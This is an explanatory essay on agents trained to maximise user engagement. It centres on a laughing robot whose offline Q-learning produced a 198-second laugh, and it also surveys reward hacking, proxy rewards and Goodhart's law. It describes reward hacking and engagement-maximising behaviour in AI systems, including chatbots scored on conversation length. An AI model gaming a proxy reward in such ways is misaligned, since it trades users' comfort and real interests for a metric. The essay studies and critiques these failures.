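# Agents trained to maximise user engagement: how they learn unnatural behaviour, and what comparison with human data can catch

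## Engagement as a training target

In *Speech Driven Backchannel Generation Using Deep Q-Network* (2019), Hussain, Erzin and colleagues trained software for a social robot to laugh at the moments that would best keep a person engaged in conversation. One version produced a 198-second laugh, although the longest laugh in the human recordings it learned from lasted about nine seconds.

Engagement here means how much a person attends to an interaction and wants it to continue. Designers of tutoring robots, companion robots and chatbots have ordinary reasons to want more of it. A pupil who has stopped listening, for example, learns very little. No instrument measures engagement directly, so designers train the machine to increase something they can count, and it may do so by behaving in ways that no person would behave or enjoy. One way to catch this problem is to compare the statistics of the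 machine's behaviour with recordings of people. How much this catches depends on how the machine learns and what its designers reward.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by reward and penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) surveys its use in robots that interact with people, and the basic setup is the same throughout. The agent (the robot or program that learns) observes its situation through sensors and takes an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new situation follows. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward over time.

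*A Mimetic Strategy to Engage Voluntary Physical Activity In Interactive Entertainment* (Wiratanaya and Lyons, 2017) describes a small example, a prototype cartoon mime called iMime that is meant to entertain people with dementia and give their carers a rest. The situation is the routine the mime is performing and whether the viewer is watching. The actions are the routines it can switch to, and the reward is 1 while the viewer looks at the mime and 0 otherwise.

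Since rewards arrive over time, a designer has to settle how much the later ones count. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ, does this. A reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its face value, and the agent maximises the sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The laughing robot made 40 decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, so a reward one second away kept about 67 per cent of its value and one ten seconds away kept less than 2 per cent. The training objective gave almost no weight to the state of the conversation a minute later.

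Many agents, iMime and the laughing robot among them, work by estimating a Q-value for each action: the whole discounted sum to expect if the agent takes that action now and chooses well afterwards. The estimates have to satisfy

Q(situation, action) = reward + γ × (highest Q-value in the next situation)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the mime can either repeat a gag or pause. Repeating the gag holds the viewer's gaze now, for a reward of 1, but leaves the viewer slightly bored. The best continuation from there is worth 4. Pausing earns nothing now, but the best continuation is worth 6. The Q-values are 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 for the gag and 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for the pause, so the policy picks the pause. Wiratanaya and Lyons wanted this kind of behaviour because they had noticed that street mimes often perform an act that is not funny in itself but helps the performance later.

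The estimates start out wrong, and iMime corrects them by trial. Every two seconds it has a 50% chance of changing its routine. When it changes, it picks the routine with the highest estimated value seven times in eight, and a different one otherwise. Without those exceptions, it would never correct its estimate of a routine it had undervalued.

However, trial and error with live people is slow. One robot in Akalin and Loutfi's survey took 14 days of encounters to learn when to wait, look, wave or offer its hand. The same survey reports that human trainers give less feedback as they grow bored or tired, and that simulated people are a doubtful substitute because the relevant human behaviour is hard to model. Hussain, Erzin and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Recurrent Q-Learning for Backchannel Generation Towards Engaging Agents*, add that training with live people would require the most patience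 while the policy was still bad.

In offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings instead of live encounters. For the laughing robot, Hussain and colleagues used recordings of two people talking, treating one speaker as the agent and the other as the agent's environment. They cut each conversation into steps, each consisting of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. A computer can go over these steps repeatedly to fit the Q-values, so nobody has to sit through the agent's early attempts.

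Offline reinforcement learning looks for a policy that would have earned more reward than the recorded people did, whereas an imitating agent copies what they did. Hussain and colleagues chose it because their recordings came from a project unrelated to engagement, and they saw no reason to treat the speakers as near-perfect models. The method is therefore meant to produce some departure from the human pattern.

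An agent trained only on recordings can't correct its estimates by testing them on live viewers. If its estimate for some action is too high because the recordings hardly contain that action, the error remains. A live viewer would look away, and the estimate would fall. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, distinguish this problem of thin data coverage from that of a reward that measures the wrong thing. An agent can have both problems.

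### What designers count

Engagement is a hard training target to define. Oertel, Castellano and colleagues (2020), in *Engagement in Human-Agent Interaction*, note that the word has been used for several related but different concepts. *HUI360* (2026), which presents a dataset for predicting when people will interact with a robot, calls the notion notoriously vague. Hussain and colleagues adopt Poggi's definition of engagement as the value a participant places on being together with the other person and continuing the interaction. Engagement in this sense is a state of mind, but cameras and microphones record only behaviour.

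How engaged a user looks can differ from how they feel about interacting with a robot. Miyoshi, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) point out in *User Experience Estimation in Human-Robot Interaction* that most engagement scores rest on an outside observer's judgement. A user who holds a robot's gaze may score as highly engaged while feeling uncomfortable or frustrated. Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026) note in *When Should Robots Intervene?* that a person busy with a hospital task may look away from a robot and still be willing to interact with it.

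So designers use a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that the agent maximises in place of what they want. For iMime, it is gaze time. A joke-telling robot in Akalin and Loutfi's survey was rewarded for the listener's audible laughs and visible smiles. Another robot in the survey adjusted how it spoke based on button presses worth +1 or −1, much like the thumbs-up vote under a chatbot's answer.

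Chatbot companies can measure engagement in several ways. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used Chai Research's chat app to measure conversation length, the share of replies that users asked the chatbot to regenerate, star ratings, and retention, the fraction of users who return on a given day after their first conversation. Day-thirty retention is closest to what a company wants, but it takes thirty days to measure, whereas conversation length is available within hours. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but that it tracks, among other things, whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. It also acknowledges that measuring usefulness takes more than knowing whether users liked an answer in the moment.

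Irvine and colleagues explicitly assume that users who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often. This is plausible, but training on conversation length relies on the converse, that people who talk for longer have found the chatbot captivating, which does not follow. In the simplest version of their scheme, a reply counts as engaging if the user sends any message after it, including an angry message or a request to explain the reply.

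The laughing robot had a more elaborate proxy, which goes back to a 2010 study of people making canapés. Rich, Ponsler and colleagues, in *Recognizing Engagement in Human-Robot Interaction*, filmed pairs of people at a table and coded about nine minutes of film for what they called connection events. There are four kinds:

- one person directs attention to an object and the other looks at it too
- the two look at each other's faces
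- one speaks and the other promptly responds, as with a question and its answer
- the listener gives a backchannel, a small signal such as a nod or an "uh-huh" while the other person speaks

Rich and colleagues proposed that the shorter the average time between events, the faster the "pace" of the interaction, and they took a slowing pace as evidence that engagement was weakening. Hussain and colleagues dropped the first kind of event, because the speakers in their recordings had no objects to look at together, and counted laughs and smiles among the backchannels. For a stretch of T seconds they calculated

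mean time between events = T ÷ (number of events in T)

pace = 1 ÷ (mean time between events)

They set T at 15 seconds. Five events in 15 seconds come 3 seconds apart on average, a pace of 0.33 per second. A sixth event cuts the average gap to 2.5 seconds and raises the pace to 0.40, which increases the reward by a fifth. The increase is the same whether the sixth event is a delighted laugh or a polite nod from someone who wants to leave.

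The original figures already gave reason to be cautious about rewarding pace. The canapé makers averaged 5.7 seconds between events, a pace of 0.18. Rich and colleagues then had three students play a game with a robot, in which the student pointed at a coloured plate and the robot named the colour. The average there was 3.0 seconds, a pace of 0.33, so a reward based on pace would score the game well above preparing food with another person. Rich and colleagues attributed the difference to how little thought the game required. They also found a 70-second gap between events among the canapé makers, with no sign that anyone had lost interest; one of the pair was busy with a detailed job on the table. A 15-second window would have recorded a pace of zero for most of that gap.

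These criticisms barely apply to Rich and colleagues. They built a measure of engagement for a robot to use alongside other evidence, such as what the person was saying, and they left the effect of laughing and smiling for later study. Hussain and colleagues later used the measure as a training target.

### Reward hacking and the shape of ordinary behaviour

Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the real aim. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) links it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) repeats a stock example, in which a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course.

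Skalse and colleagues also give the example of a cleaning robot. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and has a real value of 1, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and has a real value of 2. The worse job therefore gets the higher proxy reward. By their definition, a proxy is hackable if at least one pair of policies is reversed in this way.

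That test is strict, and Laidlaw and colleagues offer one closer to the way designers choose proxies. They start from an ordinary way of behaving, the "base policy". A reasonable proxy rises and falls with the real aim as long as behaviour stays ordinary. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Under their definition, reward hacking has occurred when an agent maximises such a proxy and achieves less of the real aim than the base policy would have. For a conversational robot, the natural base policy is the way people talk to each other. In recorded conversations, more nods and laughs may well go with livelier talk. But a designer cannot use that correlation to judge a listener who laughs for three minutes, because the recordings contain no such listener.

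A histogram helps describe ordinary behaviour exactly. For laughter, it groups the recorded laughs by length into half-second bins and shows the share of all laughs in each bin. These shares are a distribution of behaviour. In Hussain and colleagues' recordings, laughs lasted 0.95 seconds on average and 9.17 seconds at most, so most of the histogram is at the left, with a thin tail of rare, long laughs to the right.

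An average can hide extreme values. If one laugh of 198 seconds is added to 999 laughs of 0.95 seconds, the average rises only to 1.15 seconds, which still looks human. On the histogram, the 198-second laugh is more than twenty times as far out as the longest human laugh. A distribution-matching check compares the agent's whole distribution with that of people. It usually reports a divergence, a number that is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ.

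A histogram of laugh lengths doesn't show when each laugh came, so an agent could match it perfectly and still laugh at news of a death. Laidlaw and colleagues use a fuller description, the occupancy measure, which gives the share of time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action.

### Engaging, human-like, comfortable

An agent that passes a check on laugh lengths has laughs about as long as people's. The check doesn't measure whether people find the agent engaging or are comfortable with it.

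Hriscu and colleagues' experiment shows that measuring engagement alone can fail to reveal how intrusive people find a robot. They had 32 volunteers prepare a patient's tray in a mock hospital storeroom, once with each of two robot strategies. Under the first, the robot followed the volunteer around and spoke up when they turned or moved. If they talked without facing it, it might reply, "I would appreciate it if you look at me when we are talking". Under the second, it kept its distance and offered help when the volunteer turned towards it or reached a difficult point in the task. Engagement scores on a standard questionnaire were 3.64 for the first strategy and 3.57 for the second, a negligible difference. On a five-point scale of intrusiveness, the scores were 2.88 and 1.91, a gap much too large to put down to chance.

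Comfort did not determine which robot people preferred, either. Fourteen volunteers chose the insistent robot, fifteen chose the restrained one, and three had no preference. Some who chose the insistent robot agreed that it intruded but said they liked the company.

Human-likeness is also different from engagement. A robot that reproduced the average listener in a set of recordings would be human-like, but no more engaging than that listener. Human behaviour is not always pleasant, either. To give volunteers a bad experience with a robot, Miyoshi and colleagues had it interrupt, mishear and repeat questions, all of which people do to each other daily. Their list of behaviours for a good experience included a pop performance with music and dance, which is unusual in a conversation.

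Comparing an agent's behaviour with human recordings tests only whether it is human-like. Hussain and colleagues made the comparison because they expected laughs lasting several minutes to be unnatural and therefore uncomfortable. That is sensible for such an extreme case, but the comparison used human-likeness as a proxy for comfort, much as pace was a proxy for engagement.

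## A robot taught to laugh from recorded conversations

Hussain and colleagues published two studies of the laughing robot in 2019. The first tried two learning methods and measured how long the agent's laughs lasted. The second tried two kinds of neural network and measured how much of the time the agent laughed. No live user took part in either, so a computer produced the three-minute laugh while playing through old conversations.

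### Ten hours of actors

The conversations come from IEMOCAP, a collection made for research on how people express emotion. Ten professional actors, in pairs of one man and one woman, performed 151 scripted and improvised dialogues, about ten hours in total. The human standard for the robot's laughter is therefore a small group of actors playing emotional scenes.

Hussain and colleagues used each dialogue twice, swapping which actor stood for the agent. This gave them 302 sequences and about 3 million steps, one for every 25 milliseconds.

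The situation at each step is a list of 209 numbers describing how the other speaker sounded over the past second. These numbers come from 19 measurements of the sound. Thirteen capture the shape of its spectrum, and the other six are loudness, pitch, how confidently the software detected a pitch, and how fast each of those three was changing. Hussain and colleagues calculated 11 statistics for each measurement, such as the mean and the range, for a total of 209. The list doesn't include words, facial expressions or anything about what the agent itself has been doing.

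At each step, the agent chooses only whether to laugh for the next 25 milliseconds. A human laugh of average length, 0.95 seconds, corresponds to 38 decisions in a row to laugh, and the laugh ends at the first decision not to. Laughter fills about 1.5 per cent of the recorded steps, or roughly 45,000 out of 3 million. The agent has to learn everything about the effects of laughing from these steps, which amount to about 1,200 laughs of average length.

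### Fitting the values

Both learning methods in the first study train a network that takes in the 209 numbers and outputs two Q-values, one for laughing and one for not laughing. The agent takes the action with the higher value.

Riedmiller (2005), in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, introduced the older method, known as NFQ. He wanted to solve a problem with neural networks: adjusting one to give a better value in one situation can spoil its values in others. His solution was to store all the experience and refit the network to the whole of it each time:

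1. Start with a network whose Q-values are arbitrary.
2. For every recorded step, calculate a target, which is the reward plus γ times the network's higher Q-value in the next situation.
3. Train the network until its Q-value for each recorded action is close to the target.
4. Calculate new targets with the new network, and repeat.

Suppose the actor did not laugh at one step, the pace was 0.25, and the network's Q-values for the next situation are 24.0 for laughing and 23.5 for not laughing. The target is 0.25 + 0.99 × 24.0 = 24.01. It is calculated as if the agent will laugh next, even if the actor stayed quiet there too. If 24.0 is too high, the error carries over into the Q-value for the earlier step.

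NFQ worked well on the problems for which Riedmiller designed it. In one simulated problem, a controller had to keep a pole upright by pushing it left or right. About two minutes of random pushing gave NFQ enough data to balance the pole for five minutes in every test, in all 50 repetitions. But Riedmiller had three advantages that were missing for the laughing robot. Random pushing tries every action often, he could run the finished controller to see whether the pole fell, and in two harder problems he kept adding attempts by the latest controller to the data.

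The newer method descends from the deep Q-network, or DQN. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a DQN to learn seven Atari games from screen pixels. According to Hussain and colleagues, DQN differs from simpler Q-learning in two ways. It trains on stored steps in random order, because consecutive steps are too alike to teach the network much. It also takes its targets from an older copy of the network, which is updated only periodically so that the targets stay fixed between updates.

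Hussain and colleagues adapted DQN to fixed recordings and called the result batch-DQN. It draws steps from the recordings and adds one to a pool, much smaller than the full set, only if the recorded action matches the one the current policy selects. Early in training, the policy mostly copies the recorded action, so most steps are added. Later, it mostly selects the action with the higher Q-value, so the pool fills with steps where the actor did what the agent would now do.

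Hussain and colleagues compared the methods by calculating the Bellman residual, the average squared gap between the two sides of the Q-value equation. It was 0.057 for NFQ and 0.037 for batch-DQN, which means typical gaps of about 0.24 and 0.19. They took the lower figure as a sign of a better policy. However, the residual only measures whether the network's values are consistent with the recorded rewards and with each other. If the network overestimates the value of laughing in situations where no actor laughed, no step in the recordings would reveal the error. Even the smaller gap is large for this task, because laughing for 25 milliseconds can hardly change the value of a conversation by 0.19. Errors of that size could easily determine whether the agent laughs.

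### How long the agents laughed

Hussain and colleagues then compared the lengths of the agents' laughs with those of the actors.

| | Mean (seconds) | Maximum (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 0.95 | 9.17 | 0.89 |
| NFQ | 1.15 | 198.45 | 3.18 |
| Batch-DQN | 0.76 | 46.45 | 0.99 |

The longest NFQ laugh is 7,938 consecutive decisions to laugh, which would fill about five sixths of an average dialogue. Batch-DQN did better, and its laugh lengths were also closer to the actors' when compared using a divergence. Its longest laugh is still five times as long as the longest in the recordings, even though the mean and standard deviation of its laugh lengths look human.

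The standard deviations show that such laughs were rare. A 198-second laugh is so far from the mean that even one would push the standard deviation above 3.18 unless the set contained at least 3,800 or so laughs. So if the table pools all the laughs, no more than about one NFQ laugh in 3,800 was that long. Someone who listened to a few minutes of output could easily have missed it.

### A network with a memory

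In the second study, Hussain and colleagues kept the recordings, the 209 numbers and the reward, but tested whether one second of sound is enough to describe a situation, since the same second of speech can follow a joke or an argument. They compared the ordinary network with a recurrent one, which carries information forward from step to step. They trained the recurrent network on two-second runs of speech because whole dialogues made the training unstable. Runs of six seconds produced much the same Q-values. They also trained an imitator, a network that learned only to predict when the actors laughed.

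Both reinforcement-learning agents laughed more than half the time, at least 33 times as often as the actors, who laughed about 1.5 per cent of the time. Hussain and colleagues remark in their introduction that a conversation may become very uncomfortable if the other person laughs all the time.

They dealt with the problem by converting the two Q-values into a probability of laughing and letting the agent laugh only when that probability exceeded a threshold. By raising the threshold, they could make the agent laugh as rarely as they liked. This controls the total amount of laughter, but the length of each laugh only indirectly. If the user's speech keeps the probability above the threshold for a minute, the agent laughs for a minute. The second study doesn't report laugh lengths, so it is unknown whether the threshold removed the very long laughs.

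### Why the laughs ran on

Hussain and colleagues explain that both methods learned to laugh more often than the actors did because the average reward in the recordings is higher where there is laughter. They suggest that later work could constrain the laughs to natural lengths. Their explanation covers why the agents laughed often, but not why one laugh lasted three minutes. The rest of the explanation is inferred from the design.

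Laughter may accompany a high reward without causing it. Suppose that half of all conversation is lively, with a pace of 0.4, and half is flat, with a pace of 0.2. The actors laugh in 2.5 per cent of the lively steps and 0.5 per cent of the flat ones, and their laughter has no effect on anything. Five out of six laughing steps then belong to lively conversation, so the average pace is 0.37 at laughing steps and 0.30 at all others. A network that couldn't tell lively conversation from flat would estimate that laughing raises the pace by 0.07. With better information, it would compare laughing with not laughing in lively conversation alone and find no difference. Loudness and pitch give the laughing robot some of this information, but words and faces would give it more, and the second study proposes adding them.

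Laughs also raise the reward by definition, because they count as connection events. Neither study specifies whose laughs count, though either party can give a backchannel in Rich and colleagues' scheme. If the agent's laughs do count and the 15-second window ends at the current step, the laugh adds one event at every laughing step in the recordings, which raises the pace by 1 ÷ 15 = 0.067. This is because the longest recorded laugh lasted 9.17 seconds, so the start of the laugh was always inside the window. Rich and colleagues time events from their start, so a laugh would stop raising the pace after 15 seconds, but no actor laughed for that long.

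On this reading, a 198-second laugh is a poor way to increase the pace, because many short laughs with gaps between them would produce far more events. The robot therefore differs from the racing boat that circled to collect bonus items, since the boat had found a good way to score. The reward favoured laughing a lot, but errors in the robot's Q-values are probably needed to explain why it laughed without a break.

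NFQ and batch-DQN were trained on the same recordings with the same reward, but the longest laugh was 198 seconds with one method and 46 seconds with the other, so the reward can't explain the difference.

Q-learning tends to overestimate the value of actions. If two actions are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the higher estimate will be too high three times out of four and will exceed the true value by 0.5 on average. Each target uses the higher Q-value from the next situation, so the excess passes back from step to step. An agent trained on recordings can't correct the excess by trying actions out, and it has only 1.5 per cent of the steps to learn about laughing from.

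Chu, Gottumukkala and Barhorst (2025), in *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot*, measured how much NFQ can overestimate returns. They recorded five people playing draughts against a robot that chose its facial expressions and difficulty level at random. They then trained six offline methods on the resulting 232 steps, using 48 combinations of settings for each method. The average return in the recordings was −1.36, while NFQ's estimates averaged 29.75 and one reached 323.68. An estimate above −1.36 is not necessarily wrong, because a good policy should beat random behaviour. But 323.68 is impossible, because the reward in this game could never exceed 1 and, with a discount factor of 0.99, even an endless run of perfect rewards is worth only 100.

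DQN's estimates in the same comparison averaged 0.75. Chu and colleagues suggest that NFQ suffers because it lacks a separate network for the targets, so the targets change while the network is being trained to match them. That criticism doesn't apply to NFQ as Riedmiller described it, since he calculated all the targets before each round of fitting. It may well apply to the laughing robot, because Hussain and colleagues report that their error fell when they added a separate target network. The draughts data are tiny compared with 3 million steps, so the size of NFQ's errors there is a poor guide to their size in the laughter studies, but the finding that NFQ is less stable than DQN does carry over.

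Bayramoğlu, Erzin and colleagues (2021), at the same university, again trained an agent on IEMOCAP to laugh in ways that would maximise engagement. In *Engagement rewarded actor-critic with conservative Q-learning for speech-driven laughter backchannel generation*, they used conservative Q-learning, which holds down Q-values that might be too high. Their agent's rate of laughter was closer to the actors' than that of earlier Q-learning methods. This is further evidence that overestimation caused the excess laughter, but not proof, because a method that penalises unfamiliar actions will tend to stay near the recorded behaviour whatever the cause.

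Even with inflated values, an agent might stop laughing if its inputs included how long it had been laughing. This agent's only input is how the user has sounded over the past second, so it makes its five-thousandth consecutive decision to laugh in the same way as its first. A person who has laughed for ten seconds, by contrast, is out of breath and has probably noticed the other person's expression. The recurrent network in the second study has a longer memory of the user's speech, but its inputs still don't include the agent's own laughter.

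A recorded user also cannot react to the agent. When the agent laughs at a point where the actor did not, the other actor carries on with the scene, so the agent never encounters a user's reaction to a long laugh during training. The measured lengths have the same limitation, since 198 seconds is how long the agent laughs when the user ignores it. After half a minute, a live user would presumably fall silent or ask what was so funny. The change in sound might end the laugh, or the silence might set off another one.

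Raising the discount factor would not be enough to teach the agent when to stop laughing. At 0.99, the agent looks ahead about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100 steps, or 2.5 seconds, so a user's annoyance after ten seconds of laughter hardly affects the decision to start laughing. But the agent decides again every 25 milliseconds, and at nine seconds the annoyance would be only one second away and would count for a good deal. The agent could take this into account only if it knew how long it had been laughing and its training data included people becoming annoyed, and a higher discount factor would provide neither.

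### Estimating engagement without a user

Hussain and colleagues also estimated how much engagement each policy would produce. They had no live users, so they used off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of one policy from behaviour recorded under another. The version they used, step-wise weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to the parts of the recordings where the actor behaved as the new policy would.

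Suppose an actor meets ten similar situations, laughs in one of them and stays quiet in the other nine. The reward after the laugh is 0.4, and after each quiet moment it is 0.3. A new policy would laugh nine times out of ten. The weight of each recorded action is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the actor's:

weight of the laugh = 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9

weight of each quiet moment = 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.11

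The single laugh has a weight of 9 and the nine quiet moments have a combined weight of 1, so the estimated reward of the new policy is (9 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3) ÷ 10 = 0.39. The laugh has 90 per cent of the weight in this estimate.

A conversation consists of many decisions, so the method multiplies these ratios along a stretch of recording. Write ρₜ for the product of the ratios from the start of a stretch up to step t, and rₜ for the reward at that step. The estimated value is

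V = sum over t of γᵗ × (sum of ρₜrₜ over all stretches ÷ sum of ρₜ over all stretches)

At each step, the step-wise method takes a weighted average of the rewards in all the stretches, then adds up the averages with the usual discounting. "Step-wise" means that the reward at step t depends only on the decisions up to that point. Hussain and colleagues estimated the actors' probabilities from what the actors did in the most similar recorded situations.

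The stretches were 250 steps (6.25 seconds) long in the first study and 200 steps (5 seconds) long in the second. Dividing each value by the sum of its discount weights (91.9 for the first study and 86.6 for the second) converts it back to an average pace, which is easier to picture as a number of connection events.

| | Estimated value | Events per 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First study: actors | 23.15 | 3.8 |
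| First study: NFQ | 24.32 | 4.0 |
| First study: batch-DQN | 27.57 | 4.5 |
| Second study: actors | 21.47 | 3.7 |
| Second study: ordinary network | 24.8 | 4.3 |
| Second study: recurrent network | 30.7 | 5.3 |

(The methods section of the first study gives the stretch length as 100 steps instead of 250. That would imply 5.5 events per 15 seconds for the actors, which doesn't fit the 3.7 in the second study, so 250 is the more likely figure.)

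The second study also concludes that the reinforcement-learning agents would produce more engagement than the imitator. Every trained agent in the table scores above the actors on estimated engagement, including the NFQ agent with its 198-second laugh. Anyone who judged the policies by that estimate alone would have preferred the NFQ agent to a human listener and missed the unnatural behaviour that its laugh lengths revealed.

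There are several reasons to distrust these values. The most basic is that the weights quickly become so uneven that a calculation over millions of stretches can depend on only a handful of them. In the first study, Hussain and colleagues gave a probability of 0.9 to the action that the policy recommends and 0.1 to the other. Suppose two stretches are alike, including in the actors' own probabilities, except that the actor departs from the policy's recommendation at ten steps (a quarter of a second) in the first and never in the second. The first stretch then gets 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times less weight. In the second study, which used 0.95 and 0.05, the factor is 19¹⁰, or about 6 trillion.

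The problem is worst for a policy that laughs a lot. Where it would laugh for a whole 6.25-second stretch, the only recordings that count are those in which an actor laughed for nearly all of that time. There can't be many of these, because the average laugh lasts less than a second. The stretches also overlap, because each one starts a single step after the last. The longest human laugh, at 9.17 seconds, contains nearly 120 stretches, which aren't independent evidence because they all come from the same laugh. The first study gives no margin of error for its values, so a reader can't tell whether NFQ's advantage over the actors, about one extra event every 80 seconds, is more than noise.

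The 0.9 also creates a mismatch between the policy being evaluated and the trained agent. Importance sampling needs probabilities, but the trained agent simply takes the action with the higher Q-value. A policy that continues laughing with a probability of 0.9 at each step will stop after ten steps on average, or a quarter of a second, and has practically no chance of laughing for 198 seconds. The estimated value of 24.32 therefore applies to a robot that repeatedly starts and stops laughing, while the 198-second laugh must have come from one that strictly follows its Q-values. Even without this mismatch, a stretch of 6.25 seconds covers only about a thirtieth of the long laugh, so the estimate could not have captured what happens to a user in the second minute.

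Reweighting also does not prevent correlation from being mistaken for cause. In the example with ten situations, the estimate of 0.39 is right only if the laugh caused the reward of 0.4. If the actor laughed because the conversation was already lively, a policy that laughs nine times out of ten will get much less. The method is sound when the description of the situation includes everything that influenced both the actor's choice and the reward, but one second of pitch and loudness leaves out much of that. Training has the same weakness, so the evaluation is likely to repeat any mistake made in training.

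The recurrent network's value of 30.7 is probably also too high because it is the highest of several that Hussain and colleagues calculated, each at a different threshold. When estimates are noisy, the highest tends to be too high, for the same reason that the higher of two Q-values does. The recurrent network may still be the better one, as it also had the lower Bellman residual.

Only a live test could show how people respond. Hussain and colleagues left that test for later, and *Training socially engaging robots* (2022) reports an experiment with a robot head that nodded and smiled.

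## Why maximising a proxy pushes behaviour to extremes

Three general results suggest that other rewards and other recordings could also produce excesses like the laughing robot's. The first is about rewards that leave out something people value. The second is about rewarding a step towards a goal as well as the goal itself. The third is about errors in learning from recordings, which can lead to strange behaviour even when the reward is perfect.

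### What the reward leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) describe the state of the world as a list of attributes that people want more of. Resources are limited, so some combinations are impossible, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. A designer gives an agent a proxy reward that depends on only some of the attributes. The agent then changes the world in small steps to raise that reward as far as possible.

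They prove that if this process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest level there. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy reward, then spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy reward, so the process could not have settled.

A robot that laughs can serve as an example, with invented numbers. The attributes are pace and comfort, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and the limited resource is time. If the laughs are short, more laughter means more connection events and a faster pace, but it makes the user less comfortable. When laughter fills a share x of the time, let

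pace = 10 × √x

comfort = 10 × √(1 − x)

real value = pace + 3 × comfort

The proxy reward is pace alone.

| Share of time laughing | Pace (proxy reward) | Comfort | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 30.0 |
| 1.5% (the actors' share) | 1.2 | 9.9 | 31.0 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 9.5 | 31.6 |
| 25% | 5.0 | 8.7 | 31.0 |
| 50% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 28.3 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10.0 |

If a robot starts at the actors' share of laughter and laughs more, the real value rises at first, peaks when it laughs 10 per cent of the time, and falls back to its starting level at about 25 per cent. The proxy reward keeps rising until the robot laughs all the time and comfort is zero. A designer who tested only up to 10 per cent would find that pace and real value rise together.

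Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but rewards only the first two because they are easier to measure. In their simulation, the total value rose at first, then levelled off and fell. Rewarding any other pair of attributes also ended in a loss.

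As they acknowledge, driving an attribute to its minimum need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. A second theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit, so that the real value eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough.

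In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that these conditions miss the ordinary cases. In one of his examples, the real value is the sum of two attributes that can't fall below zero. An agent that starts with 2 of each and maximises only one of them ends with about 4.25 of that one and none of the other. The total rises from 4 to about 4.25, because the second attribute could fall by only 2. If the agent started with 3 of each, the total would drop from 6 to about 4.25. Neth also objects that the theorem excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can still do harm in those cases.

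He proposes a simpler condition. If an attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one, then maximising the proxy must eventually leave things worse than they were. The laughing example meets this condition, since no conversation with zero comfort is worth more than 10 and the actors' conversation is worth 31. Real conversations probably meet it too, since even a very lively pace is unlikely to make up for a complete lack of comfort.

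However, the theorem describes only where the process ends, not how quickly it gets there, so an agent whose training stops early may never reach the harmful part. It also assumes that the attributes compete for some limited resource. If the robot could only nod, and a well-timed nod raised the pace without reducing comfort, nothing would push comfort down.

### Paying for a means to an end

A reward can mention the right goal and still go wrong by also paying for progress towards it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this with an example that has only three states:

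- a common state, which pays 0 and is hard to leave
- a means, which costs 1 per step and from which the agent can either stay or move on
- an end, which pays a large reward and then returns the agent to the common state

Suppose the reward at the end is 20, and the agent has a 1 in 50 chance of reaching the means each time it tries to leave the common state. A full trip then takes 52 steps on average: 50 in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. The total reward is 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.37 per step, which is the best the agent can do. The worst policy is to go to the means and stay there, losing 1 at every step.

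Suppose the designer's proxy reward gives +1 at the means instead of −1, and is otherwise correct. A full trip yields 21 in 52 steps, or 0.40 per step, while staying at the means yields 1 per step. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to stay at the means forever, which is the worst policy under the true reward.

This happens because the agent rarely gets a chance to reach the end. If it had a 1 in 5 chance of leaving the common state, a full trip would take only 7 steps on average and earn 3 per step, and the agent would keep going to the end.

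Marklund and colleagues describe the designer's error as a blend of reward with value, where the value of a state includes the rewards expected after it. The means has a high value because the end is one step away. In the example it is worth about 18 more than the common state, although being there costs 1. A proxy that is 90 per cent true reward and 10 per cent value would pay about 0.93 for the means, which is more than enough to keep the agent there. The share of value needed to cause the problem is roughly

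chance of leaving the common state + 1 ÷ (reward for the end) = 1/50 + 1/20 = 7 per cent

Their theorem states that any fixed share, however small, leads to the worst policy if the end is rewarding enough and rare enough.

Such blends can arise in ordinary design work, where designers often reward intermediate steps because an agent rewarded only at the goal learns slowly. They can also arise when a program learns a reward from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. People tend to prefer the clip they expect to lead to more reward later, and a program that ignores this will count that expected future reward as part of the clip's own reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and clips of a single step, the learned reward equals the value up to a constant.

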